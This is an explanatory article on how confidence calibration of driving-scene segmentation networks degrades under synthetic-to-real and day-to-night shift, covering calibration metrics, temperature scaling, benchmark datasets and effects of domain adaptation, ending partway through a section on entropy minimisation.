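# Calibration of driving-scene segmentation under synthetic-to-real and day-to-night shift

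## Pixel confidence, calibration and the two shifts

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving cars need this information to plan where they can go. The neural networks that do this give each label a confidence between 0 and 1. A network is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of labels that are correct. For example, about 80% of the pixels it labels with confidence 0.8 should be labelled correctly.

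Labelling street photographs by hand is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often train a network on images from a computer game, where labels are cheap, or on daytime photographs that are already labelled, and then run it on real streets or at night. Accuracy falls sharply after either change, but confidence falls much less, so the network becomes overconfident, meaning that its confidence is higher than the share of its predictions that are correct. Domain adaptation, which adds unlabelled images of the new kind to the labelled training images, recovers much of the accuracy. Researchers report conflicting results on how it affects calibration.

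### From an image to a confidence at each pixel

Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, treat segmentation as a classification problem that the network solves once per pixel. A photograph of 2048 × 1024 pixels then means about two million classifications. For each pixel the network outputs one raw score per class, and these scores go by the name of logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of a pixel into probabilities:

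$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Each pixel's class probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The class with the largest probability becomes the pixel's label, and that probability is the confidence.

A pixel with three possible classes, road, pavement and terrain, might have logits (4, 2, 1). Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the network labels the pixel road with confidence 0.844. The formula does not guarantee that 84% of such pixels are road. Doubling all three logits would leave the label unchanged but raise the confidence to 0.98.

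A pixel's confidence matters because other parts of the vehicle can act on it. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car that uses a network to detect pedestrians and other obstructions. When the network cannot confidently tell whether something is in the way, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) argue similarly that a confidence map can help the decision-making system avoid the fatal consequences of a wrong label, such as a missed pedestrian. Suppose a planner slows the car whenever confidence in the lane ahead drops below 0.8. If the network reports 0.95 on pixels there that it gets right only 60% of the time, the planner will not slow the car, even though the network's accuracy is well below the threshold.

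### Measuring accuracy and calibration

The simplest accuracy score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct label. Large classes dominate it. Pedestrians cover 0.36% of the pixels in one widely used set of game images, according to *Better than Average* (2026), so a network that missed every pedestrian there would lose only about a third of a percentage point. Most researchers therefore report mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union of a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If 100 pixels show a pedestrian, and the network labels 80 pixels as pedestrian and is right on 60 of them, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. The mIoU is the average of this score over all classes, so the pedestrian class counts as much as the road class. Neither pixel accuracy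 nor mIoU takes into account how confident the network is in its labels.

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0, 1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this on a single pixel, which is either right or wrong, so all the measures work on groups. A reliability diagram sorts pixels into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against its confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. The diagram does not show how many pixels each bin holds, so a large gap in a nearly empty bin looks as bad as the same gap in a full one.

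Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram to one number and weights each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of pixels in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of pixels, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the mean confidence within the bin. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins. Three are enough to show the arithmetic, for an invented patch of 1,000 pixels:

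| Confidence range | Pixels | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.105 |

The ECE is 0.130, and most of it comes from the crowded top bin. Over the whole patch, mean confidence is 0.805 and accuracy is 0.685, a difference of 0.120. The ECE is larger because it uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so the slight underconfidence in the lowest bin adds to the total instead of cancelling part of the other gaps.

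Published ECE figures use different units. Guo and colleagues and Cygert and colleagues report ECE as a percentage, so the patch above would score 13.0. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report it as a fraction in *DA-Cal*, which presents a method for calibrating adapted segmentation networks. Their ECE is also class-balanced, meaning that each class counts equally regardless of how many pixels it has.

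ECE has a blind spot: a network that labelled every pixel road, with a confidence equal to the share of road pixels, would score zero. Many papers therefore add two measures that look at the probability of the true class. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is also the usual training loss under the name of cross-entropy, is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

where $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that the network gave to the true class of pixel $i$. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer:

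$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{C}(p_{i,k} - y_{i,k})^2$$

with $y_{i,k}$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. If the example pixel is indeed road, its NLL is 0.17 and its Brier score 0.04. If it is pavement, the two are 2.17 and 1.50. The Brier score of a pixel cannot exceed 2, while NLL has no ceiling, so a few pixels with almost no probability on the true class can dominate an NLL average. Lower is better for both. Both also reward accuracy as well as calibration, so a fall in NLL after adaptation may come entirely from better labels.

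### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for overconfidence leaves the trained network alone and divides its logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the logits (4, 2, 1) become (2, 1, 0.5), and the probabilities change from (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) to (0.629, 0.231, 0.140). The label is still road, but the confidence has dropped by about 0.2. A temperature below 1 would sharpen the probabilities.

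Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a classifier's output. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes, and in the example it rises from 0.52 to 0.91. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted class, so it leaves pixel accuracy and mIoU unchanged.

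To choose $T$, a developer takes labelled images that the network did not train on and finds the temperature with the lowest NLL. At $T = 2$ the example pixel's NLL rises from 0.17 to 0.46 if it is road and falls from 2.17 to 1.46 if it is pavement. If many pixels have these logits and each is either road or pavement, the higher temperature gives a lower average NLL once more than about 29% are pavement. The fit makes the same trade-off over every pixel in the set. The best temperature is easy to find because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the set contains at least one error. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%.

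The direct way to extend temperature scaling to segmentation is to use one temperature for all pixels of all images. Local temperature scaling instead predicts a separate temperature for each pixel, so a blurred kerb can get a higher one than the open road in front of it. Both methods are usually fitted on labelled images, and Guo and colleagues state that this assumes the training, validation and test images come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when a network trained on images from a game is used on real streets, and its developer has no labels from those streets to fit a new temperature.

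### The images behind the two shifts

Five datasets recur in this literature. The source domain is the set of labelled images a network trains on, and the target domain is the different kind of images it must work on.

| Dataset | Images | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 24,966 labelled | Frames from a video game | Source |
| SYNTHIA | 9,400 labelled | Computer-generated towns | Source |
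| Cityscapes | 2,975 training, 500 validation | Real streets by day, in fair weather | Target for game images, source for night |
| Dark Zurich | 2,416 night and 2,920 twilight without labels, 201 night with labels | Real streets in Zurich | Target |
| ACDC | 1,000 fog, 1,006 night, 1,000 rain, 1,000 snow | Real roads in Switzerland | Target |

Game images are appealing because they can be labelled quickly. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) intercepted the traffic between the game Grand Theft Auto V and the graphics hardware. They used it to find patches of pixels that shared the same shape, surface texture and shading program, which almost always belong to one type of object. An annotator labelled a patch once, and software copied the label to matching patches in other frames. Labelling 98.3% of the pixel area took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per image, compared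 with about 90 minutes for a Cityscapes image.

SYNTHIA comes from a purpose-built graphics engine. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (Toldo, Maracani and colleagues, 2020) describes its scenes as European-style towns under varied light and weather, with lower visual quality than GTA5. SYNTHIA's labels match only 16 of the 19 Cityscapes evaluation classes. A network trained on it would score zero on the three classes it never sees, so even perfect segmentation of the other 16 would give a 19-class mIoU of only about 84%. Researchers therefore score SYNTHIA-trained networks on the 16 shared classes, or sometimes on 13. *Global and Local Texture Randomization for Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation* (2021) applies the same 19-class and 16-class limits to Mapillary, a collection of real street photographs. Averages over 16 and 19 classes are not directly comparable.

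GTA5 to Cityscapes and SYNTHIA to Cityscapes are the two synthetic-to-real tests. The first is still in use in 2026, in *Better than Average*, which treats GTA5 images as familiar and Cityscapes images as shifted. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) introduced Cityscapes. Cordts and colleagues filmed it in 50 cities, most of them German, from spring to autumn, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. In the dataset, 5,000 images have fine labels. The labels for the official test images are not public, so adaptation researchers usually adapt models on the 2,975 training images without their labels and test on the 500 validation images.

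In the day-to-night tests, Cityscapes is the source instead of the target. To collect Dark Zurich, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020) drove the same laps by day, at twilight and after dark. Their paper, *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, uses the twilight images as an intermediate stage in adaptation. Annotators labelled the 201 night images with the help of daytime photographs of the same places.

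ACDC is larger and uses the 19 Cityscapes classes, but only a quarter of its images show night. Each recording shows a single condition, and the fog recordings, for example, were made in daytime. A score for Cityscapes to ACDC as a whole therefore mostly reflects bad weather, and a claim about night needs a separate score on the night images. Of the 1,006 night images, 400 are for training and 500 are test images whose labels are withheld, which leaves 106 labelled images outside the training set for computing calibration error.

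### Source-only, adapted and oracle networks

A typical experiment compares three networks on the same labelled target images. The source-only network trains on the source domain and runs on the target without adaptation. The adapted network trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images before deployment. The oracle trains with target labels and serves as a reference for what the architecture can do. Adaptation does not always beat the source-only network. Sakaridis and colleagues measured a source-only mIoU of 38.0 on ACDC as a whole, compared with 33.4 for one adaptation method, AdaptSegNet, and 45.7 for another, FDA.

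The comparison is fair only if all three networks share an architecture. Li and colleagues tested one adaptation method on an older convolutional network and three on a newer transformer, so each architecture needs its own source-only baseline. Their oracle scores are identical for GTA5 and SYNTHIA, although they compute the SYNTHIA metrics over 16 classes. The SYNTHIA oracle row therefore probably covers 19 classes, which would make it only a rough reference for the 16-class results.

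Toldo and colleagues sort adaptation methods into seven overlapping categories, one of which covers methods that change source images to match the style of the target. Three families of methods matter most for confidence.

Feature alignment aims to make a segmentation network's features for target images indistinguishable from its features for source images. Usually a second network, the discriminator, is trained to identify an image's domain from these features, while the segmentation network is trained to make the discriminator fail. What the segmentation network learned from the source labels should then apply to target images. Some methods align the output maps instead, since these are simpler than the features. The alignment objective does not include confidence, but output alignment can raise it indirectly. Networks tend to be more confident on source images, and alignment makes the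 target outputs resemble the source outputs.

Entropy minimisation acts directly on confidence. Because predictions are confident on source images but uncertain on target images, it adds a penalty on the entropy of the target predictions. The network can lower this penalty by separating the classes better, as intended, or by becoming more confident in the labels it already gives. The penalty pushes confidence up, whereas a temperature above 1 lowers it.

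In self-training, the network learns from its own predictions on target images, or from those of a teacher, often a slowly updated copy of itself. A hard pseudo-label is the single most probable class, and a soft pseudo-label is the full set of class probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is $p - y$, the predicted probabilities minus the label. For the example pixel with the hard pseudo-label road, that is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). Each training step raises the road logit and lowers the others, and the gradient reaches zero only when the confidence reaches 1, whether or not the pixel is road. With a soft pseudo-label, it reaches zero when the network's probabilities match the teacher's. Toldo and colleagues warn that a network can reinforce its own mistakes this way, so most self-training methods keep only the most confident pseudo-labels, although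 this filter depends on the confidence being reliable.

Researchers hold three views on how adaptation relates to calibration. Some think adaptation harms calibration, because training on the network's own predictions raises its confidence on wrong pixels as well as right ones. Others think adaptation improves calibration, because accuracy rises towards a confidence that was already high. Still others think calibration needs a separate correction either way, because no adaptation method is designed to match confidence to accuracy on the target domain.

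## How overconfident networks are before any adaptation

All three views start from the source-only network, because adaptation either reduces or adds to its calibration error on the target domain. In 2021 that error was above 20% for an ordinary network trained on GTA5 and run on images of real streets. Simple changes to the training images cut it to about 5%. Newer architectures and better pretraining have since improved accuracy much more than calibration.

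### From GTA5 to real streets

Cygert and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+, a convolutional segmentation network, on 22,466 GTA5 images and tested it on the other 2,500 GTA5 images and the 500 Cityscapes validation images. In a second experiment, they trained on Cityscapes and tested on Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD), a set of real road images that includes rain, snow, night and open country. The networks in the table below all use ResNet-101 as the backbone, which extracts features from the image, and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

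| Trained on, tested on | Augmentation | mIoU | Pixel accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Highest possible mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5, GTA5 | None | 80.8 | 96.6 | 0.16 | 96.8 |
| GTA5, Cityscapes | None | 25.4 | 60.1 | 23.36 | 83.5 |
| GTA5, Cityscapes | Colour jitter | 40.4 | 83.7 | 6.50 | 90.2 |
| GTA5, Cityscapes | Style transfer | 40.0 | 83.9 | 5.06 | 89.0 |
| Cityscapes, Cityscapes | None | 74.1 | 95.5 | 1.49 | 97.0 |
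| Cityscapes, BDD | None | 42.8 | 83.9 | 9.55 | 93.5 |
| Cityscapes, BDD | Colour jitter | 49.1 | 89.4 | 5.07 | 94.5 |

On GTA5 the network without augmentation was almost perfectly calibrated. On Cityscapes it mislabelled four pixels in ten, and its ECE was 23.36%.

The last column of the table follows from the two before it. Because gaps of opposite sign do not cancel in ECE, it can never be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and pixel accuracy:

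$$\bigl|\,\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \overline{\mathrm{acc}}\,\bigr| \le \mathrm{ECE}$$

Mean confidence on Cityscapes was therefore within 23.36 points of the 60.1% accuracy, so it was at most about 83.5%. It was that high only if every bin was overconfident, which is the usual direction of error after a domain shift. On GTA5, mean confidence was within 0.16 points of the 96.6% accuracy. If every Cityscapes bin was overconfident, confidence fell by about 13 points between the two datasets while accuracy fell by 36.5. A well-calibrated network with a mean confidence of 83.5% would mislabel about 16.5% of pixels, but this one mislabelled 39.9%. If some bins were underconfident, mean confidence was below 83.5% and fell by more than 13 points.

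### Why some researchers call the same networks underconfident

These numbers help explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. *ADVENT* (Vu, Jain and colleagues, 2018) proposed entropy minimisation as an adaptation method for segmentation, based on the observation that source-only networks are over-confident on source-like images and under-confident on target-like ones. Its evidence was a set of maps of prediction entropy at each pixel. Entropy was high only along object borders in game scenes, while the maps for real streets were noisy, with high entropy across large areas.

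Vu and colleagues compared confidence on the target with confidence on the source, whereas calibration compares confidence with accuracy on the same images. A network with a mean confidence of 83.5% on the target can therefore be "under-confident" in the first sense, because its confidence on GTA5 is 96.6%, and overconfident in the second, because its accuracy on the target is 60.1%. High confidence on GTA5 was not a calibration fault in the network that Cygert and colleagues trained, because its accuracy there was equally high.

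Whether target confidence is compared with source confidence or with target accuracy affects what counts as a repair. The first comparison makes target confidence look too low, which suggests raising it to the source level, by about 13 points in the GTA5 example. If accuracy stayed at 60.1%, the gap between confidence and accuracy would then widen from 23 points to more than 36. Accuracy would have to reach about 73% to keep the gap at 23 points, and about 97% to close it.

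### Augmenting the source images

The two augmentations in the table use no target images, so they are not domain adaptation. Colour jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training images. Style transfer repaints an image in the style of a painting, and Cygert and colleagues used the repainted version half the time. They expected both to make the network rely less on texture, which differs between a game and a photograph.

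Colour jitter alone raised pixel accuracy on Cityscapes from 60.1% to 83.7% and cut ECE from 23.36% to 6.5%. It did little harm on GTA5, where mIoU fell by 0.2 points and ECE rose from 0.16% to 0.21%. Much of the gain came from classes that fill large parts of a street scene. Intersection over union rose from 29.9 to 80.3 for road, from 47.4 to 76.6 for sky and from 48.2 to 83.0 for car. Since ECE counts every pixel equally, mislabelled road adds far more to it than mislabelled bicycles do.

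If every bin was overconfident both times, the network's mean confidence rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose by much more.

Style transfer gave about the same accuracy as colour jitter and a slightly lower ECE, 5.06%. The difference is small for a comparison of two trained networks, but it recurred with another backbone. With Xception-41, style transfer gave an ECE of 4.05% on Cityscapes and 3.74% on BDD, compared with 7.3% and 4.5% for colour jitter. A larger backbone, Xception-65, did not help, with an ECE of 7.47% on Cityscapes when trained with colour jitter. The same study reduced the error further by averaging several networks, but this is a correction rather than a property of any one source-only network.

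Random colour changes during training lower ECE from 23% to 7% without any target images. An adaptation method that achieves the same reduction from an unaugmented baseline has done no better than colour augmentation. Reported gains in calibration therefore depend heavily on how the source-only network was trained.

The shift from Cityscapes to BDD was milder, since both datasets contain real photographs. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points and ECE rose from 1.49% to 9.55%. Colour jitter roughly halved ECE, to 5.07%.

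Three of the shifted results have almost the same pixel accuracy, between 83.7% and 83.9%, but their ECEs differ by almost a factor of two, at 5.06%, 6.5% and 9.55%. The Cityscapes-trained network on BDD has the highest ECE, and its mean confidence could have been as high as 93.5%, compared with 89% to 90% for the augmented GTA5 networks.

### Newer architectures

By 2023 transformers had become popular for segmentation, and they performed better on unfamiliar images than older networks did. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether transformers' confidence was also more reliable by testing a large group of networks trained on Cityscapes, without adaptation. The group contained older ResNet-based networks, three families of transformers (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers.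 Each network kept its original training recipe. The test images came from Cityscapes, ACDC and IDD, a dataset filmed in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore.

De Jorge and colleagues computed ECE on 20,000 random pixels per image, after checking that the value stabilizes above about 10,000 pixels. Two other calibration measures, one with equally filled bins and one without bins, led to the same conclusions.

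The newer networks lost far less accuracy than the ResNets between Cityscapes and ACDC. De Jorge and colleagues measured error as 100 minus the mIoU, divided by the lowest error that any network had on Cityscapes. This relative error roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the ResNets. Calibration error, normalised in the same way, rose about 40-fold for all the networks.

The factor of 40 is so large partly because the best Cityscapes ECE, the number they divided by, was tiny. The unnormalised values, which de Jorge and colleagues give for a few of the networks, are easier to interpret:

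| Network | Pretraining | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, ACDC | ECE, Cityscapes (%) | ECE, IDD (%) | ECE, ACDC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 76.4 | 47.5 | 0.67 | 5.18 | 19.47 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k | 76.5 | 46.7 | 0.65 | 5.20 | 19.63 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-1k | 80.4 | 58.8 | 0.77 | 5.53 | 18.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 81.6 | 60.6 | 0.81 | 5.27 | 20.07 |
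| Segmenter | Original recipe | 76.2 | 63.2 | 0.83 | 4.14 | 18.59 |
| SegFormer-B5 | Original recipe | 80.9 | 59.4 | 1.93 | 6.46 | 21.37 |

Each network's ECE was 11 to 30 times as high on ACDC as on Cityscapes. The increases in percentage points were nearly identical, ranging from 17.8 to 19.4. On ACDC, Segmenter's mIoU was almost 16 points higher than ResNet-50's, but its ECE was less than one point lower. Across all the networks, de Jorge and colleagues found no clear relation between mIoU and ECE on any of the three datasets.

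If Segmenter also labelled more pixels correctly than ResNet-50, as its mIoU suggests, then an almost equal ECE means its confidence was higher too. Another of their tests supports this, using the average confidence over each image to tell unfamiliar images from Cityscapes images. A small ResNet-18 separated the two best, and the newer networks did worse than the ResNets. Confidence was therefore a weaker sign of unfamiliar surroundings in the networks that handled those surroundings better.

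On ACDC, the newer networks were better than the ResNets at giving wrong pixels lower confidence than right ones, although on Cityscapes they were worse. This could help a planner that only needs to know which parts of an image to trust least, but one that uses a fixed confidence threshold, such as 0.8, could not rely on it.

The ACDC values are surprisingly high for networks of this accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of wrong pixels. If an ECE of 19% comes from overconfidence, at least 19% of the pixels were wrong. The colour-jittered network from 2021 mislabelled only 16.3% of Cityscapes pixels, even though its mIoU of 40.4 is well below that of most networks in this table. However, the two accuracy scores relate differently on different images, and a network that mislabels the whole sky at night gets many pixels wrong at once.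 De Jorge and colleagues measured accuracy by mIoU, so the share of wrong pixels is unknown.

Side experiments suggest that neither pretraining on more data nor training for less time is an easy remedy. Pretraining ConvNeXt on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories and many more photographs than the 1,000-category ImageNet-1k, raised its mIoU on ACDC by 1.8 points, but also raised its ECE by 1.1 points. Halving SegFormer's training time cut its ECE on Cityscapes from 1.93% to 1.07% but left its ECE on ACDC almost unchanged, at 21.27%, so good calibration on the source domain did not indicate good calibration on ACDC.

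### Pretrained foundation models

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images for fine-tuning on many tasks. Fine-tuned foundation models have raised accuracy under domain shift well above its 2021 level. The experiments that vary only the pretraining do not show that broad pretraining also reduces overconfidence.

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest public comparison, the BRAVO challenge, which drew nearly 100 submissions. In its first track, teams could train only on Cityscapes. The organisers measured mIoU and ECE on ACDC and on four altered versions of Cityscapes validation images, with raindrops on the lens, light flares, inserted objects or random backgrounds. They excluded pixels covered by a flare or an unknown object.

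Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) describe their winning entry in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels on a large curated image collection, and used a single linear layer as the decoder, the part that turns features into class scores. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a small DeiT-III transformer pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, and tried Mask2Former, a more elaborate decoder that predicts a set of regions and a class for each.

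| Backbone and size | Decoder | mIoU | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, small | Linear | 44.9 | 1.7 |
| DINOv2, small | Linear | 66.5 | 2.5 |
| DINOv2, base | Linear | 71.7 | 2.1 |
| DINOv2, large | Linear | 75.9 | 1.7 |
| DINOv2, giant | Linear | 77.6 | 1.8 |
| DINOv2, giant | Mask2Former | 78.2 | 5.0 |

In the cleanest comparison, between the two small networks, replacing ImageNet-1k pretraining with DINOv2 raised mIoU by 21.6 points but also raised ECE slightly, from 1.7% to 2.5%. The area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct pixel has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 89.2% to 91.8%. The decoder affected ECE more than pretraining did. Mask2Former nearly tripled the giant network's ECE while adding 0.6 points of mIoU.

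An ECE of about 2% after a domain shift is remarkably low. Kerssies and colleagues applied no calibration method, and they call for further investigation into why the error was so low. Even the weakly pretrained network reached 1.7%, so the cause is more likely something their networks shared, such as the simple decoder or the fine-tuning recipe, or the test itself.

Averaging over the test sets explains only part of the difference in ECE between the two studies. Four of the five sets show Cityscapes streets, which may be much easier than ACDC. But if the 1.7% average weights each set equally, the ECE on ACDC can be at most five times that, or 8.5%, which is less than half of what de Jorge and colleagues measured on the same dataset. Excluding the most uncertain pixels may account for some of the remaining difference, but neither study isolates the cause.

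Other BRAVO entries appear to have far worse calibration. The organisers' SegFormer-B5 baseline has an ECE of 30.7%, and their Mask2Former baseline has one of 55.1%. Most of the Mask2Former error must come from confidence that was too low. The baseline's confidence ranked right and wrong pixels no better than chance, and with a random ranking the challenge's precision-recall score for correct pixels roughly equals the share of correct pixels. That score was 90.4%, so about 90% of pixels were correct and overconfidence could contribute only about 10 points. The likely reason for the low confidence is that teams could submit any score as their confidence, and this baseline uses a method for spotting unknown objects, whose output need not behave like a probability. The baselines' high ECEs therefore don't prove that foundation models fixed severe overconfidence.

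In the second track, teams could add other labelled real and synthetic driving datasets, including GTA5, but their overall results were no better than those of teams that used Cityscapes alone.

Two studies from 2026 are less favourable to foundation models. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) trained networks on either Cityscapes or VIPER, a dataset of simulated driving scenes, and tested each network on both. Their study is one of the few recent tests of a synthetic-to-real shift outside adaptation research. They used the Mask2Former decoder throughout and compared ResNet-50, the transformer Swin-B, and DINOv2 as backbones. Calibration worsened sharply under the shift, although the paper plots the absolute errors without tabulating them. No backbone was consistently best, and DINOv2 did not dominate as it had in BRAVO.

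The choice of decoder and problems with training help explain why the two results differ. Smith and Ferrie paired DINOv2 with Mask2Former, the decoder that gave the worst calibration among the BRAVO winners' own networks. They also had trouble training the network, which had an mIoU of 75.2 on unshifted Cityscapes images, below the 77.4 of the much older ResNet-50. They blame the lack of variety in the driving datasets, but the BRAVO winners fine-tuned on Cityscapes alone and had no such difficulty. The comparison is better evidence of how sensitive these models are to fine-tuning than of the value of their pretraining.

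Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, used a different foundation model, SAM2, built to outline objects of any kind. They attached a standard decoder to its smallest version, fine-tuned the whole network on Cityscapes, and tested it on the same streets with the heaviest available levels of artificial rain and fog.

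| Test images | mIoU | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 76.6 | 0.95 |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 54.0 | 3.09 |
| Cityscapes with artificial rain | 46.7 | 5.09 |

In rain the network lost about 30 points of mIoU, about as much as ResNet-50 lost between Cityscapes and ACDC. Its ECE rose by only 4 points, compared with 19 for the ResNet. The smaller rise may be due to SAM2's pretraining, but it may equally be due to the images, since artificial rain over familiar streets is a narrower change than real bad weather in another country. Landgraf and colleagues did not train the same network without that pretraining, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

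They conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee reliable confidence, and another of their results supports this. When they fine-tuned the same pretrained model on 795 photographs of indoor scenes and tested it on others from the same collection, its ECE was 16.8%, even without domain shift. That is more than three times the error that the same design had on Cityscapes in heavy rain, though they advise caution with the 16.8% figure because the network's mIoU was only 43.6.

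## The view that adaptation gains accuracy at the cost of calibration

Some researchers argue that adaptation raises confidence more than accuracy. For example, a method might raise accuracy from 60% to 75% and mean confidence from 80% to 97%. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin before and after adaptation, ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so it rises from 20% to 22%.

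### Accuracy and error rising together in image classification

The best evidence for this pattern comes from image classification, not segmentation. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, used Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles: art, clip art, product photographs and everyday photographs. Each ordered pair of styles is one adaptation task, for 12 in all. They trained a ResNet-50 on the source style, with and without various adaptation methods, and measured accuracy and ECE on the target style. Accuracy and ECE both rose from the source-only network, which was the least accurate, to an adaptation method called MDD, which was the most accurate. They found the same pattern on two other collections, Office-31 and ImageNet-Sketch, and with four more adaptation methods.

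Wang and colleagues show the source-only errors only in charts, but they tabulate the errors of three adapted networks. Averaged over the 12 tasks, ECE was 23.0% for MDD, 27.9% for CDAN and 28.8% for MCD. MDD, the most accurate method, had the lowest ECE of the three but was still worse calibrated than the source-only network. Among the adapted networks, higher accuracy did not always come with higher calibration error.

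The adapted network's confidence depended little on its accuracy in the results for CDAN, which uses a discriminator to align the two domains. Mean confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, so the last column below gives that sum as an upper bound.

| Source and target style | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Highest possible mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art to clip art | 49.4 | 40.2 | 89.6 |
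| Everyday to clip art | 54.4 | 36.4 | 90.8 |
| Clip art to art | 57.6 | 35.8 | 93.4 |
| Clip art to everyday | 70.4 | 21.9 | 92.3 |
| Art to everyday | 75.5 | 17.8 | 93.3 |
| Everyday to product | 80.7 | 14.5 | 95.2 |

If every bin was overconfident, the network's mean confidence stayed between 90% and 95% even though the share of pictures it labelled correctly ranged from 49% to 81%. This assumption is reasonable because fitting a single temperature with target labels cut the average calibration error of all three methods to about 6%.

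This result is hard to carry over to driving scenes for two reasons. First, the comparison with source-only networks leaves out VisDA-2017, which pairs simulated objects with real ones and is the collection closest to a shift from game images to real streets. On VisDA-2017, MDD had an ECE of 30.5% and MCD had one of 25.7%. Second, the result lacks a mechanism. Wang and colleagues point to the general tendency of deep networks to be overconfident, which does not explain why an adapted network should be more overconfident than a source-only one. The clearest reasons to expect rising confidence apply to entropy minimisation and self-training, whereas MDD, CDAN and MCD all work mainly by bringing the two domains closer together.

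### Why entropy minimisation raises confidence

In *ADVENT*, Vu and colleagues added the entropy of the network's predictions on street images to its training loss. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, examined what the entropy term does to a network by rewriting the entropy of a prediction in terms of its logits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i z_i + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Minimising the sum on the left raises the logits of classes that already dominate. Minimising the logarithm lowers every logit in proportion to its probability, which restrains the leading class. Adding the two effects gives the direction in which training moves each logit:

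$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\Bigl(z_i - \sum_j p_j z_j\Bigr)$$

A logit rises if it is above the probability-weighted average and falls if it is below. For the pixel with logits (4, 2, 1) for road, pavement and terrain, that average is 3.65, so the step of (0.30, −0.19, −0.11) raises the road logit and lowers the other two. The formula does not use the true class, so the step is the same even if the pixel is really pavement. Except for exact ties, the logits stop changing only when one class has all the probability.

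The push on the road logit is almost twice the 0.156 that a hard pseudo-label would give the same pixel. Ma and colleagues also show that this push weakens as confidence approaches 1, so entropy minimisation acts most strongly on pixels of intermediate confidence. If confidence is at all related to correctness, many of the network's mistakes are among these pixels.

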